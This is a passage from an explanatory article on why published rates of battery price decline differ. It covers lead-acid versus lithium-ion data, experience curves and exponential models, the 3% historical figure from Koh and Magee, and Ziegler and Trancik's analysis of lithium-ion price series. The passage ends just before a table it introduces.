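# Cost Trends in Energy Storage: What Lead-Acid and Lithium-Ion Batteries Show About Forecasting

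## What does it mean for energy storage to get cheaper?

Rechargeable batteries store electricity as chemical energy for later use. They have become cheaper over time, and people who plan power grids or electric cars want to know how fast prices will keep falling. Published estimates range from about 3% a year to more than 20%. Much of the gap arises because long historical records consist mostly of lead-acid prices, while recent ones consist mostly of lithium-ion prices.

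A lead-acid battery has one electrode of metallic lead and one of lead dioxide, in sulfuric acid. As it discharges, both electrodes turn into lead sulfate, and charging reverses the reaction. The French physicist Gaston Planté built the first one, which was also the first rechargeable battery, in 1859. According to *The Early-Modern History Of The Lead Acid Battery* (2025), the technology succeeded commercially only after the engineer Camille Faure developed the pasted plate, a lead grid with lead-oxide paste pressed into it. Faure's design dates from about 1881 and suited factory production. Lead-acid batteries still start most car engines, drive forklifts and keep data centres running through power cuts. In *Technology Strategy Assessment*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Babinec (2023) put the world market in 2020 at about 500 gigawatt-hours and $40 billion.

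As a lithium-ion battery discharges, lithium ions move through an organic liquid from a graphite electrode to a second electrode, and they move back as it charges. The material of the second electrode varies between types, but is usually a metal oxide or phosphate. Sony brought the first cells to market in 1991. Lithium-ion batteries hold far more energy for their size than lead-acid batteries (150 to 500 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, against 25 to 100, in Babinec's figures), which suited them to portable electronics and later to cars. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026), portable electronics accounted for nearly half of all battery demand in 2015 and less than 5% in 2025. Electric vehicles now account for more than 70% of lithium-ion battery demand, and energy storage, mainly for power grids, accounts for over 15%.

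### The price of a kilowatt-hour

The usual measure is the price per kilowatt-hour of capacity, which is what a buyer pays for a battery divided by the energy it can hold when full. As a rough example, Babinec's market figures of $40 billion for 500 gigawatt-hours work out to $80 per kilowatt-hour, averaged over everything from car batteries to backup units.

The price of battery capacity is easy to confuse with the price of electricity because both are given per kilowatt-hour. A household that pays 30 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity uses it once, whereas a battery with a kilowatt-hour of capacity can deliver that amount many times. Price per kilowatt-hour of capacity leaves out how many times the battery can do this (its cycle life), what each delivery costs over the battery's lifetime, and how fast the energy can flow (its power). Kittner, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) point out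 in *Grid-scale energy storage* that dollars per kilowatt would give more weight to power and less to the duration of storage, but most datasets use dollars per kilowatt-hour.

A price also needs a statement of what the buyer gets. Batteries reach their users in stages of assembly, and each stage adds parts and expense. Kittner and colleagues give an indicative breakdown for an installed storage system:

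| Level | What it adds | Share of installed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Electrodes, electrolyte, separator, container | 19% |
| Module | Connections between cells, charge regulator, enclosure | Included in the pack |
| Pack | Wiring, housing, temperature control, management electronics | 11% |
| System at the factory gate | Inverter, outer container, controller | 35% |
| Installed system | Transport, installation, commissioning | 35% |

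With these shares, halving the price of cells would reduce the price of the installed system by less than a tenth. A rate measured for cells therefore can't be assumed to hold for systems. The levels are not fixed either, since some recent car batteries have no modules and their cells are built directly into the pack.

Lead-acid prices show the same spread. For a 100-megawatt grid installation that can run for ten hours, Babinec lists the batteries themselves, the "storage block", at $219 per kilowatt-hour in 2021. Power equipment, integration, project development and construction bring the total to a little over $400. Both figures are far above the $80 market average, but any of the three could be called the price of lead-acid storage.

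A battery's cost is what the maker spends to produce it, while its price is what the buyer pays. A study of how an industry gets better at making things would ideally use costs, but Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found price data much more common for lithium-ion, and most studies use prices instead. Prices, however, also change when profit margins do. IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes today's record low battery prices partly to losses among suppliers. Many producers of the material for one of the battery's two electrodes have sold at a loss since 2023, while CATL, the largest battery maker, earned an operating margin of 18% in 2025. Over a few years, a falling price may therefore reflect suppliers' shrinking margins more than better manufacturing. Kittner and colleagues trust a price trend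 to reflect a cost trend only after at least ten years of prices or a hundredfold rise in cumulative output, and few new storage technologies meet either condition.

The last adjustment is for inflation, which matters most when prices fall slowly. If a battery gets 3% cheaper each year in real terms while general prices rise by 3%, its nominal price hardly changes, and a forecaster using nominal prices would see almost no progress. If the real decline were 13%, the nominal price would still fall by about 10%. Ziegler and Trancik converted their prices to 2018 dollars using an index of US prices. Schmidt (2019), in *The Future Cost of Electricity Storage*, had data in several currencies, so he removed inflation in the local currency before converting to dollars. Converting first, at each year's market exchange rate, could make a swing in the yen look like a change in battery prices.

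### Two models of a falling price

Forecasters mostly use two simple models. In the first, price depends only on the date:

P(t) = P₀ × (1 − d)^t

P₀ is the starting price, t is the number of years since then, and d is the annual rate of decline, the percentage by which the real price falls in an average year. Many authors call this exponential decline Moore's law, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses the name for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time, however quickly or slowly.

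To estimate d, an analyst plots the logarithm of price against the year and fits a straight line. If the logarithms are to base 10 and the line has slope a, then d = 1 − 10^a. A slope of −0.05, for example, means a decline of about 11% a year.

The second model replaces the calendar with cumulative production, which counts every unit made since the technology appeared:

P(x) = P₁ × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, P₁ is the price of the first unit and w is a constant that sets how steeply the price falls. The model comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture and is usually called Wright's law. Wright found that the labour cost of an aeroplane design fell as a power of the number built. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he attributed this to workers' growing familiarity with the process and their better tools.

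Under Wright's law every doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by the same percentage, known as the learning rate:

LR = 1 − 2^(−w)

The experience curve, which relates price to cumulative production, is a straight line of slope −w when both axes are logarithmic. A slope of −0.32 corresponds to a learning rate of 20%. Schmidt reserves "learning rate" for cost and uses "experience rate" for price, while Ziegler and Trancik, like many others, use "learning rate" for price too.

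Neither model explains why prices fall. Experience curves use cumulative production as a proxy for experience, but economies of scale, research spending and material prices all change while production grows. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) note in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that a lower price can also raise demand, and so raise production. In that case, an experience curve would slope downwards even if manufacturers had learned nothing.

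### Converting one rate into the other

A learning rate of 20% means that cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, whereas an annual decline of 20% means that it falls by 20% each year. The annual decline produced by a given learning rate depends on how long each doubling takes.

Suppose cumulative production grows by a fraction g each year. Under Wright's law, next year's price divided by this year's is (1 + g)^(−w). A growth factor of 1 + g amounts to log₂(1 + g) doublings, and each doubling multiplies the price by 1 − LR. So:

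1 − d = (1 − LR)^(log₂(1 + g))

With a learning rate of 20% and growth of 50% a year, the price falls by about 12% a year. The logarithm of 1.5 to base 2 is 0.585, so each year's growth is a little more than half a doubling. This multiplies the price by 0.8^0.585, or about 0.878.

Holding the learning rate fixed and changing the growth shows how much of the annual figure comes from growth:

| Yearly growth of cumulative production | Annual decline at a 10% learning rate | Annual decline at a 20% learning rate |
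|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 12.2% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

Costs in two industries can fall by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, yet fall 3% a year in one and 12% a year in the other because the second is growing faster. A product that has been made for a century needs an enormous amount of new production to double its cumulative total, while a new product may double its total within a year or two. A slow annual decline is therefore weak evidence that costs fall slowly per doubling, unless the growth rate is also known.

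The conversion is exact only when growth is steady, in which case the two models describe the same path. Nagy and colleagues credit this point to the economist Devendra Sahal. They checked it on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. The slope they measured for Wright's law was close to the one they calculated from the two time trends. Because the models agree so closely, it is seldom possible to tell from past data which is right.

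The choice between the exponential model and Wright's law matters when an industry's growth rate changes. Suppose an industry with a 20% learning rate slows from 50% annual growth to 10%. The exponential model would still predict that costs fall 12% a year, while Wright's law would predict 3%. Lafond and colleagues consider the exponential model more convenient, and just as good, for forecasts that assume business as usual. Wright's law is the model to use for estimating how a policy of building more batteries would affect their price, provided that production drives cost.

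### Energy per dollar

Some studies turn the yardstick upside down and track energy per dollar, the watt-hours of capacity that a dollar buys. This figure rises as storage gets cheaper, and it rises by a larger percentage than the price falls. A battery at $200 per kilowatt-hour gives 5 watt-hours per dollar. Cut the price by 13%, to $174, and a dollar buys 5.75 watt-hours, which is 15% more. If d is the annual fall in price and u the annual rise in energy per dollar, then:

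u = d ÷ (1 − d)

The difference between a percentage fall in price and the matching rise in energy per dollar is small at slow rates and grows with the rate. A 3% fall in price is a 3.1% rise in energy per dollar, a 20% fall is a 25% rise, and a 50% fall is a doubling. A study that reports a 15% yearly improvement in energy per dollar therefore agrees with one that reports a 13% yearly fall in price, which is roughly the figure Ziegler and Trancik give for lithium-ion cells.

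### What forecasters do with the rates

Governments set cost targets, investors decide which technology to back, and energy system modellers need a future price for storage to work out how much wind and solar power a grid should have. In many of these models, the modeller enters an assumed rate of price decline instead of having the model calculate the price.

The rate at which costs fall greatly affects when a target would be met. The US Department of Energy wants storage that can supply power for ten hours or more to become 90% cheaper within a decade, which requires costs to fall by about 21% every year. At 13% a year, the same reduction would take between 16 and 17 years, and at 3%, about 76. Dates for lithium-ion alone are just as sensitive to the choice of data. When Ziegler and Trancik extended the price series from earlier studies at constant exponential rates, cells reached $75 per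 kilowatt-hour as early as 2009 on one series and as late as 2027 on another.

Small differences in the annual rate of decline also compound. Over 20 years, a battery that starts at $100 per kilowatt-hour falls to $54 at 3% a year and to $36 at 5%, so the slower forecast ends about 50% higher. At 13% the price ends near $6. A forecaster should doubt a figure that low, because the lead, lithium or nickel in a battery still costs money. For this reason, Kittner and colleagues check their projections against a minimum set by raw-material and production costs.

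## Where does the slow historical rate of about 3% a year come from?

The best-documented source of the 3% figure is *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008). It reports that the storage capacity a dollar could buy rose by 3.1% a year between 1950 and 2005, equivalent to a real price fall of 3.0% a year. The paper covers several kinds of battery, as well as flywheels and capacitors, but its cost figure is in effect for lead-acid batteries.

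### Following a function instead of a device

Koh and Magee wanted to know whether energy technology had improved as fast as information technology, whose progress they had already traced back to the nineteenth century. They were not trying to forecast battery prices. Because few devices stay in the lead for a century, they tracked functions rather than devices. A function is an operation, such as storing or transporting, applied to matter, energy or information. Batteries, flywheels and capacitors (which hold electric charge without a chemical reaction) all store energy, so they belong to the same function. When a new device overtakes an old one, the record continues with the new one.

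For each function, Koh and Magee divided what a user wants by what the user gives up to get it. For energy storage, this gave three measures: watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. They call the measure by weight "energy storage density" and the measure by volume "stored specific energy". Most engineers use these terms the other way round, so the paper's tables are easy to misread.

Their storage data run from 1884 to 2005. They used historical books and the journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for lead-acid, and mainly NASA reports for flywheels. They gave most weight to figures that appeared in more than one source, and preferred journals that covered a subject continuously over magazines that had published only one article on it.

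Koh and Magee had no reliable cost data for energy storage from before 1945, and the series they fitted begins in 1950. By then, manufacturers had been making lead-acid batteries with Faure's pasted plates for almost seventy years. The 3% figure therefore leaves out the technology's early decades, when its price may have fallen much faster.

To remove inflation, they converted prices to 2005 dollars with the GDP deflator, an index that covers all the new goods and services a country produces. They preferred it because it does not depend on a fixed basket of goods. The choice of index matters more here than it would for a fast-moving technology. An error of half a percentage point a year in the deflator would change the energy storage rate of about 3% by about a sixth, but would hardly affect the rate of 26% a year that Koh and Magee found for information storage per dollar.

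They then kept only the highest value from each period and fitted an exponential curve to those points. The result is a best-available trend, which describes only the leading device of each period.

| Measure of energy storage | Period | Annual rise | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt-hours per kilogram | 1884–2005 | 2.8% ± 0.4 | 0.94 |
| Watt-hours per litre | 1884–2004 | 3.7% ± 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Watt-hours per dollar | 1950–2005 | 3.1% ± 1.3 | 0.77 |

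The errors are 95% confidence intervals. R² is the share of variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for, and it is clearly lowest for cost. A straight line fit worse on all three measures (R² was 0.55 for cost), so Koh and Magee used the exponential rates throughout.

The interval for the annual rate of cost decline runs from 1.8% to 4.4%, a difference that becomes large when compounded over decades. At the lower rate, a dollar would have bought 2.7 times as much storage in 2005 as in 1950, and at the upper rate more than ten times as much. Quoting "3%" without the error range implies more precision than the data support.

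### Why the cost figure describes lead-acid

Lead-acid batteries stored the most energy per kilogram at the start of the record, but lithium-based cells led by the end, when the best of them stored 190 watt-hours per kilogram. Koh and Magee found that no other battery had beaten lead-acid on energy per dollar, and they saw no consistent trend towards one doing so. Although their chart included other batteries, a line through the best value of each period therefore followed lead-acid prices.

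Lithium-ion was improving quickly at the time. Ramez Naam's *Energy Storage Gets Exponentially Cheaper Too*, a blog post that draws on a 2009 Duke University study, shows the energy in $100 worth of lithium-ion batteries growing elevenfold between 1991 and 2005. That is a rise of about 19% a year, or an annual price fall of about 16%. A rise of 3.1% a year over the same 14 years adds up to only 53%. Naam's figures are second-hand and show somewhat faster improvement than Ziegler and Trancik's, but even a much lower rate would be far above 3%. Lithium-ion did not affect Koh and Magee's trend because it started at a very high price and, after 14 years of fast improvement, still cost more per unit of energy than lead-acid.

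It is less clear why Koh and Magee saw no sign that another battery might overtake lead-acid. An elevenfold rise should be visible on a logarithmic chart. Perhaps they had too few lithium-ion prices to see a slope.

Capacitors are a more extreme case. Koh and Magee found that the energy they store per dollar rose by 18.3% a year (plus or minus 10), while the energy per kilogram rose by 14.8% and per litre by 21.5%. Yet the cost trend for energy storage as a whole has the same rate, error and R² as the trend for batteries alone, so the capacitors evidently contributed nothing to it.

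By weight, capacitors still stored only about a hundredth as much energy as the best batteries. If capacitors kept improving by 14.8% a year and batteries by 2.8%, capacitors would take about 42 years to catch up. Until then, they would not appear in the best-available trend.

### How a fast improver stays out of the trend

An example with invented prices makes the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose lead-acid costs $150 per kilowatt-hour and gets 3% cheaper each year. A new lithium-ion battery costs $700 and gets 13% cheaper each year, which is roughly Ziegler and Trancik's rate. The two cost the same after t years, where:

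150 × 0.97^t = 700 × 0.87^t

t = ln(700 ÷ 150) ÷ ln(0.97 ÷ 0.87) ≈ 14.2

| Year | Lead-acid | Lithium-ion | Cheapest available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150 | $700 | $150 |
| 5 | $129 | $349 | $129 |
| 10 | $111 | $174 | $111 |
| 15 | $95 | $87 | $87 |
| 20 | $82 | $43 | $43 |
| 30 | $60 | $11 | $11 |

For the first 14 years, the cheapest available price falls by exactly 3% a year. Lithium-ion's price has fallen by three-quarters by year 10, but this doesn't affect the trend because lead-acid is still cheaper. Once lithium-ion becomes the cheaper battery, the cheapest price falls by 13% a year. The trend speeds up because it now follows lithium-ion's price instead of lead-acid's, while each battery's own price keeps falling at the same rate as before.

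A higher starting price delays the point when the new battery becomes cheaper than the old one, but doesn't change how fast the new battery improves. If lithium-ion started at $1,400, it would need about six more years to catch up with lead-acid, and the best-available trend would stay at 3% a year during those years.

An annual rate fitted to a record that spans the crossing is a mixture of the rates before and after it. An exponential fitted to the cheapest price in each year from 0 to 20 declines by 5.3% a year, but the cheapest price fell by 3% a year before the crossing and by 13% a year afterwards. The fitted rate increases with the length of the record.

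Koh and Magee's data stop in 2005, 14 years after Sony's first lithium-ion cells went on sale. Lithium-ion took longer to catch up with lead-acid on price than in the invented example, where the two are almost equal after 14 years. All of Koh and Magee's cost data therefore come from the period when the best-available trend follows lead-acid.

### What a regression on every price would give

An analyst might try to avoid this problem by fitting one line to all the prices, regardless of which battery was cheaper, but the result then depends on how many prices there are for each battery and which years they come from.

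In the simplest case, both batteries have prices for the same years, and lithium-ion supplies the same share s of the points in every year. The slope of the pooled line is then a weighted average of the two batteries' slopes on a logarithmic scale:

ln(1 − d) = (1 − s) × ln(0.97) + s × ln(0.87)

| Lithium-ion's share of the data points | Pooled annual decline |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
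| 25% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 8.1% |
| 75% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 13.0% |

The batteries are the same in every row of this table, and only the number of prices the analyst collected for each type differs. An analyst who happened to find three lithium-ion prices for every lead-acid price would report that storage gets 10.6% cheaper each year, while one who found three lead-acid prices for every lithium-ion price would report 5.6%.

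Real records are less balanced, because lead-acid prices go back decades before lithium-ion existed. As a result, a single line fitted to both can show a slower decline than either battery's. Suppose there is one lead-acid price for each year from 1950 to 2005 and one lithium-ion price for each year from 1991 to 2005. Lead-acid falls by 3% a year throughout. Lithium-ion starts at $700 in 1991, when lead-acid costs $150, and falls by 13% a year. One line through all 71 points falls by only 2.2% a year.

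This happens because the lithium-ion prices are all recent and higher than the lead-acid prices, so they raise the end of the line and make it flatter. Adding more lithium-ion prices flattens it further at first, and with five a year the pooled rate of decline drops to 1.8%. Even with fifty a year, or 750 lithium-ion prices against 56 for lead-acid, the pooled rate is only 4.3%, a third of the rate at which lithium-ion prices are actually falling.

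This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group weakens or reverses when an analyst merges the groups. A common remedy is to give each group its own starting level but the same slope. With one price a year from each battery, this gives a rate of 3.2% a year, because 56 years of lead-acid prices far outweigh 15 years of lithium-ion prices. The analyst has to give each battery its own slope too, which amounts to running two separate regressions.

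Koh and Magee's method avoids Simpson's paradox because they kept only the best value of each period. An expensive new technology therefore could not flatten their trend line, but the trend also contains no information about that technology.

### Is the 3% figure biased?

Whether the estimate of 3.1% a year is biased depends on what it is meant to measure. It is a reasonable, though imprecise, estimate of how fast the cheapest storage improved between 1950 and 2005. A telephone company with plenty of floor space and no concern about weight could buy about 3% more storage for the same money each year. Including lithium-ion batteries would have made the estimate less accurate for this purpose, since such a company had no reason to buy those batteries.

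The 3% figure is a badly misleading guide to how fast a young battery will improve, because it describes lead-acid batteries, which factories had been making for almost seventy years when the cost series began. A forecaster who applies it to lithium-ion has chosen the wrong reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a rate. Another fifty years of lead-acid prices might shrink the error of plus or minus 1.3 and make the forecaster more confident, but it would not make the lithium-ion forecast more accurate.

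But grid planners often want to know what the cheapest storage will cost in twenty or thirty years, whichever battery provides it. The 3% rate works for this until a rival becomes cheaper than lead-acid. In the invented example, a forecast made in year 0 is right for 14 years. By year 20 it is almost twice the actual price, and by year 30 it is more than five times the actual price if lithium-ion prices keep falling at the same rate. Planners could not foresee this from the best-available prices, but within a few years a separate chart of lithium-ion prices would show them converging with lead-acid prices.

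Koh and Magee argued for extending such a trend anyway, because they had found that new devices in information technology took over from old ones with little break in the long-run trend. If energy storage behaves the same way, a forecaster can extend the line without knowing which device will come next. They explained the steady trend by the growth of knowledge. Engineers build each improvement on what earlier engineers learned, so performance tends to grow by a constant percentage.

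Koh and Magee note in a footnote that this argument assumes the old and new devices draw on the same stock of knowledge, and they accept that the rate of progress might otherwise jump when a new device arrives. Lead-acid and lithium-ion batteries share some basic electrochemistry, but experience with lead grids in sulfuric acid is of limited use to someone designing a lithium-ion cell, so the assumption is doubtful here.

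The record of energy per kilogram allows a partial test, because the leading type of battery did change in that record. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives 13 values of watt-hours per kilogram from 1970 to 2004. The fitted rate is 7.0% a year, compared with Koh and Magee's 2.8% for 1884 to 2005. If both rates are right, energy per kilogram must have grown by only 1% to 2% a year before the 1970s. This check is rough, because the two series may not contain the same batteries, but it suggests that progress sped up in the decades when lithium-based cells took the lead, and that a single line fitted to 121 years hides the change.

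Koh and Magee wrote that their approach is not meant for short-term projections or projections for particular devices, and that methods which follow a single technology are better for these. They also concluded that their functional categories work less well for energy than for information, because "one progress rate cannot be denoted as characteristic of a functional category". Their results for batteries, flywheels and capacitors differed too much for a single rate to describe them all. Anyone who uses 3% as the rate for energy storage to predict lithium-ion prices ten years ahead is ignoring both warnings.

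Benson and Magee (2014), in *On improvement rates for renewable energy technologies*, nevertheless again put the improvement in battery cost at 3.1% a year, compared with 2.9% for wind turbines, 9.0% for solar panels and 21.1% for capacitors. The match with the 2008 figure suggests that they used the same battery series. They add that extending such trends without a better understanding of their causes is "not at all reliable".

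### The comparison with information storage

Koh and Magee's main conclusion was that information technology progresses much faster than energy technology. They estimated that information storage progressed six or seven times as fast as energy storage. The gap is larger on cost alone. The information a dollar could store grew by 26.2% (plus or minus 3.1) a year between 1920 and 2004, more than eight times the 3.1% for energy.

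With lithium-ion in place of lead-acid, most of this gap disappears. A price fall of 13% a year is a 14.9% rise in energy per dollar, so information storage improves only about 1.8 times as fast. The difference is easier to see over 20 years:

| What a dollar buys | Annual rise | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid capacity | 3.1% | 1.8 times |
| Lithium-ion capacity | 14.9% | 16 times |
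| Information storage | 26.2% | about 105 times |

Information still comes out well ahead, but lithium-ion's progress looks much more like that of information storage than like that of lead-acid.

This swap is arguably unfair, because picking the fastest-improving battery will always shrink the gap. The information figure covers a whole function over 84 years and several generations of device, while the lithium-ion figure covers one type of battery over about 25 years.

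However, the original comparison was already uneven. Koh and Magee mention that mechanical and electronic storage began to hold more information per dollar than printed paper only around 1990. Paper was thus the cheapest way to store information for most of the period they studied, and a trend fitted to the cheapest medium of each period would have followed the price of printing until about 1990. The 26.2% must instead describe newer devices that took some seventy years to catch up with paper.

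Lead-acid batteries, like paper in information storage, are the old, cheap technology that newer ones had to beat. Koh and Magee left paper out of their information trend, but their energy trend consists of lead-acid. Treating the old technology the same way in both trends would have made the two kinds of storage look more alike. Without lead-acid, they would have followed the newer batteries from the start and found a much higher rate. If they had instead used paper as they used lead-acid, they would have reported slow progress in information storage until about 1990 and then a sudden acceleration.

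Koh and Magee's explanation draws on the MIT engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that designers can split information devices into independent parts more easily than energy devices. At low power, a designer can mostly ignore how one component loads the next. At high power, components have to match each other or the system wastes energy, and each one gives off heat and other side effects that its neighbours must withstand. Changing one part then forces changes elsewhere. On this view, information devices improve faster because engineers can work on many parts at once without coordinating.

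Whitney's point may well explain part of the remaining gap, but it does not explain why lithium-ion improved several times as fast as lead-acid, since both turn chemical energy into electricity and have losses and heat to manage. Koh and Magee allow that side effects may differ between energy technologies, and say they have not ruled out other explanations, such as differences in demand. Modularity does not need to explain whatever part of the original eightfold gap comes from comparing an old battery with young information devices.

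### Later battery rates from the same group

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) went on to fit trends for 28 technologies in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*. Performance closely followed an exponential in time for all 28. When they replaced time with the number of patents, as a measure of effort, fewer than half the fits were as good. They concluded that time works better when the data come from many different designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory.

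That advice fits the group's aim of describing broad progress, but it does not solve the problem with batteries. An exponential can closely fit a series that follows one type of battery or one that switches between types, so a good fit is no evidence that the rate will carry over to the next type.

The later datasets also measure batteries differently. Triulzi and Magee's collection of 30 technologies uses output per dollar for solar panels, wind turbines and fuel cells, but energy per kilogram for batteries, so its 7.0% a year is not a direct measure of price trends. The 7.0% also covers a different mix of batteries from the 3.1% cost trend, which is based entirely on lead-acid. The 7.0% series runs from 1970 to 2004, and lead-acid could have had the most energy per kilogram only near the beginning, because the best batteries by that measure in the later years were lithium-based.

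Triulzi and Magee used only record-breaking values, which is stricter than taking the best value of each period. A value counts only if it beats everything before it, so the fit leaves out any stretch in which performance stagnated or got worse. This hardly matters for energy per kilogram, since engineers seldom lose the knowledge of how to make a light battery. It could matter a good deal for prices, because the fit would omit a few years of expensive lead or lithium.

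The group has since turned to patents to predict improvement rates for technologies with no long record of measured performance. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compared the rates of 28 technologies with features of their patents. The number of patents in a field was a poor predictor of its rate. The best single predictor was how often other patents cited the field's patents within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate.

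*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended the approach to 1,757 technologies, which together account for about 97% of US patents. The 30 technologies with measured rates had accounted for less than 15%, according to MIT News.

A rate predicted from patents is weak evidence about battery prices. The patent method predicts improvement in performance, which may not equal the fall in price, and its errors for individual technologies are large. For batteries in general, Triulzi and Magee's patent data implied improvement of 12.1% a year, but their measurements showed 7.0%. For capacitors, the patent data implied 8.8% and the measurements showed 14.6%. Both errors are more than five percentage points, which is larger than the 3% rate for lead-acid.

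## Why do published rates for lithium-ion disagree?

Excluding lead-acid removes the 3% rate, but the remaining rates still differ widely. Ziegler and Trancik collected 25 price series for lithium-ion cells alone and fitted an exponential decline to each. The rates ranged from 4.8% to 23% a year. A price takes 14 years to halve at the slowest rate and less than three at the fastest.

The series behind earlier studies of learning rates differed just as much. Their prices fell by 8.8% to 29% a year, and the published learning rates ran from 14% to 30%. From these series, Ziegler and Trancik got dates from 2009 to 2027 for $75 cells and from 2015 to 2042 for $20 cells. They meant these dates to show how much the data differ, not as a forecast.

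Two published rates can differ because one of them is wrong or because they measure different things. A useful test is whether the gap would close if both analysts had perfect records. It would close if the cause were a mistake in converting yen to dollars, but not if one rate were for a laptop cell and the other for a car's battery pack.

### What the 25 series contain

Nine of the 25 series follow the 18650 cell at a fixed capacity. The 18650 is a cylinder 18 millimetres across and 65 millimetres long that laptop makers used for years. None of the nine series covers more than four years, and one covers only three quarters of 2006. A rate fitted to so short a period is weak evidence of the long-run rate. A fixed-capacity series can also miss part of the progress, because manufacturers kept fitting more energy into cells of the same size and buyers moved on to the newer cells.

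These short series may explain the low end of the range. All nine are for cylindrical cells, whose rates run from 4.8% to 22% a year. Rates from series that cover all cell shapes run from 11% to 23%.

The 25 series are also not all independent. Some gave no cell shape but matched an older series for cylindrical cells so closely that Ziegler and Trancik concluded one came from the other. They warn that industry consultants, who supplied much of the data, may have taken figures from each other or from government statistics. Agreement between two series is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if they were independent.

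Two series that do seem to be separate can differ widely. The analyst Takeshita and Yoshino, in a 2014 book chapter, both gave yearly prices in yen for 18650 cells. From 1992 to 1995, according to Ziegler and Trancik, Yoshino's prices were 1.75 to 1.91 times Takeshita's. A difference in starting price has a large effect on the rate of decline. If one series falls 13% a year for 14 years, another that starts 1.8 times as high and ends at the same price falls 16.6% a year.

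### One series from many

To get a single rate, Ziegler and Trancik built a "representative series". They kept industry-wide average prices, dropped series that were clearly copies, and averaged the rest wherever they overlapped. They made one series for cylindrical cells and one for all cell shapes.

The cylindrical series averages Takeshita's and Yoshino's prices up to 2004. It includes prices from a third analyst, Pillot, from 2005, and uses only Pillot's from 2007. The series for all shapes starts with the same cylindrical prices, because manufacturers made almost no other shapes before 1994. For later years, it adds statistics from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and, from 2013, prices from the research company BloombergNEF.

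The method involves judgement about which data to include. Ziegler and Trancik left out Pillot's figures for cells of all shapes from 1995 to 1999. They had calculated those prices by dividing the value of the cells sold by their total energy capacity. Pillot's capacity totals were far below everyone else's, so the prices came out very high. Including them would have raised the early part of the series and made the decline look steeper.

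For 1992 to 2016, the two representative series give these results:

| | All cells | Cylindrical cells |
|---|---|---|
| Annual decline in price | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Learning rate, with production counted in cells | 20.4% | 24.0% |
| Growth of the yearly market since 1992 | about 13,000 times | about 2,500 times |

The annual rates are close to 13.7%, the average of the 25 separate series, so the careful selection hardly changed the central estimate. Its main benefit is to show that the extreme rates deserve little weight. It cannot remove an error that several sources share, and any mistake in Pillot's prices after 2006 directly affects the cylindrical rate.

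The two learning rates differ because the market for all cells grew faster than the market for cylindrical cells, while both prices fell by 13% a year. After 24 years at that rate, a price is down to about 3.5% of its starting level. Over roughly that period, the yearly market for all cells doubled 13.6 times, so the price fell 22% per doubling. The market for cylindrical cells doubled only 11.3 times, so the same fall in price comes to 26% per doubling. Both figures are slightly above the fitted rates because they use yearly instead of cumulative output, but the gap between the two kinds of cell is about the same.

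### Different batteries

Besides cylindrical cells, manufacturers make prismatic cells, which have a rigid rectangular case, and pouch cells, which have a flexible foil one. Cylindrical cells cost less per kilowatt-hour on average, so a price series that switches from one shape to another partway through would show a jump even if neither shape's price had changed. Ziegler and Trancik had too few prices to calculate separate rates for prismatic and pouch cells.

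The cells' intended use matters more. METI began to report car batteries separately in 2012. From 2012 to 2015, the price of car cells fell much faster than prices in most other series, and afterwards it fell more gradually. The highest rate in the earlier studies, 29% a year, apparently comes from a short series that covers only car cells.

Yet car cells have some of the lowest learning rates. A 2015 analysis by Hoffmann, which Ziegler and Trancik include in their list of earlier studies, used one analyst's data for both markets and found about 25% for mobile phone cells and 15% for car cells. If car cells became 29% cheaper each year at a learning rate of 15%, their cumulative production must have more than quadrupled annually, which is possible for a product that has only just gone on sale. By these figures, car cells improved faster than phone cells per year but more slowly per doubling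 of cumulative production.

Chemistry has since become another source of disagreement. According to IEA, packs with a lithium iron phosphate electrode were over 40% cheaper per kilowatt-hour in 2025 than packs that use nickel, manganese and cobalt, although part of the gap reflects the less demanding needs of stationary storage. The average price across both types can fall just because buyers switch to the cheaper one. For example, if one type stays at $100 and the other at $60, and the cheaper type goes from none of the market to half of it in five years, the average price falls by 4.4% a year.

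These differences between batteries are not errors, because different buyers need different rates. A phone maker that bought the same kind of cell throughout needs the rate for that cell, while a grid planner who can switch between kinds needs the average across them, including the savings from switching.

### Different years

The choice of years can change the result even within one dataset. Ziegler and Trancik cite an analysis by Anderson that found that prices fell 9.9% a year from 1998 to 2005, but only 5.4% a year from 2002 to 2005.

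They tested the effect on their own data. Using the representative prices for all cells, and production measured in energy, they calculated a learning rate for every interval of seven years or more between 1991 and 2016, about 200 in all. Every calculation used the same price and production series, and only the first and last years varied.

The average slope on the experience curve was −0.366, equivalent to a learning rate of 22%, with a standard deviation of 0.128. Slopes within one standard deviation of the average correspond to learning rates of 15% to 29%, so a single dataset can produce nearly the whole range of published rates.

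Results were more consistent for longer intervals and for more recent ones. The average rate showed no clear trend from earlier to later intervals, so there is no sign here that learning was speeding up or slowing down.

This test shows that the choice of years could produce the published spread, but not that it did. The list of earlier studies that Ziegler and Trancik compiled gives more direct evidence. The following table sorts its learning rates for small consumer cells by the first year of data, leaving out studies that did not compare price per kilowatt-hour with cumulative production:

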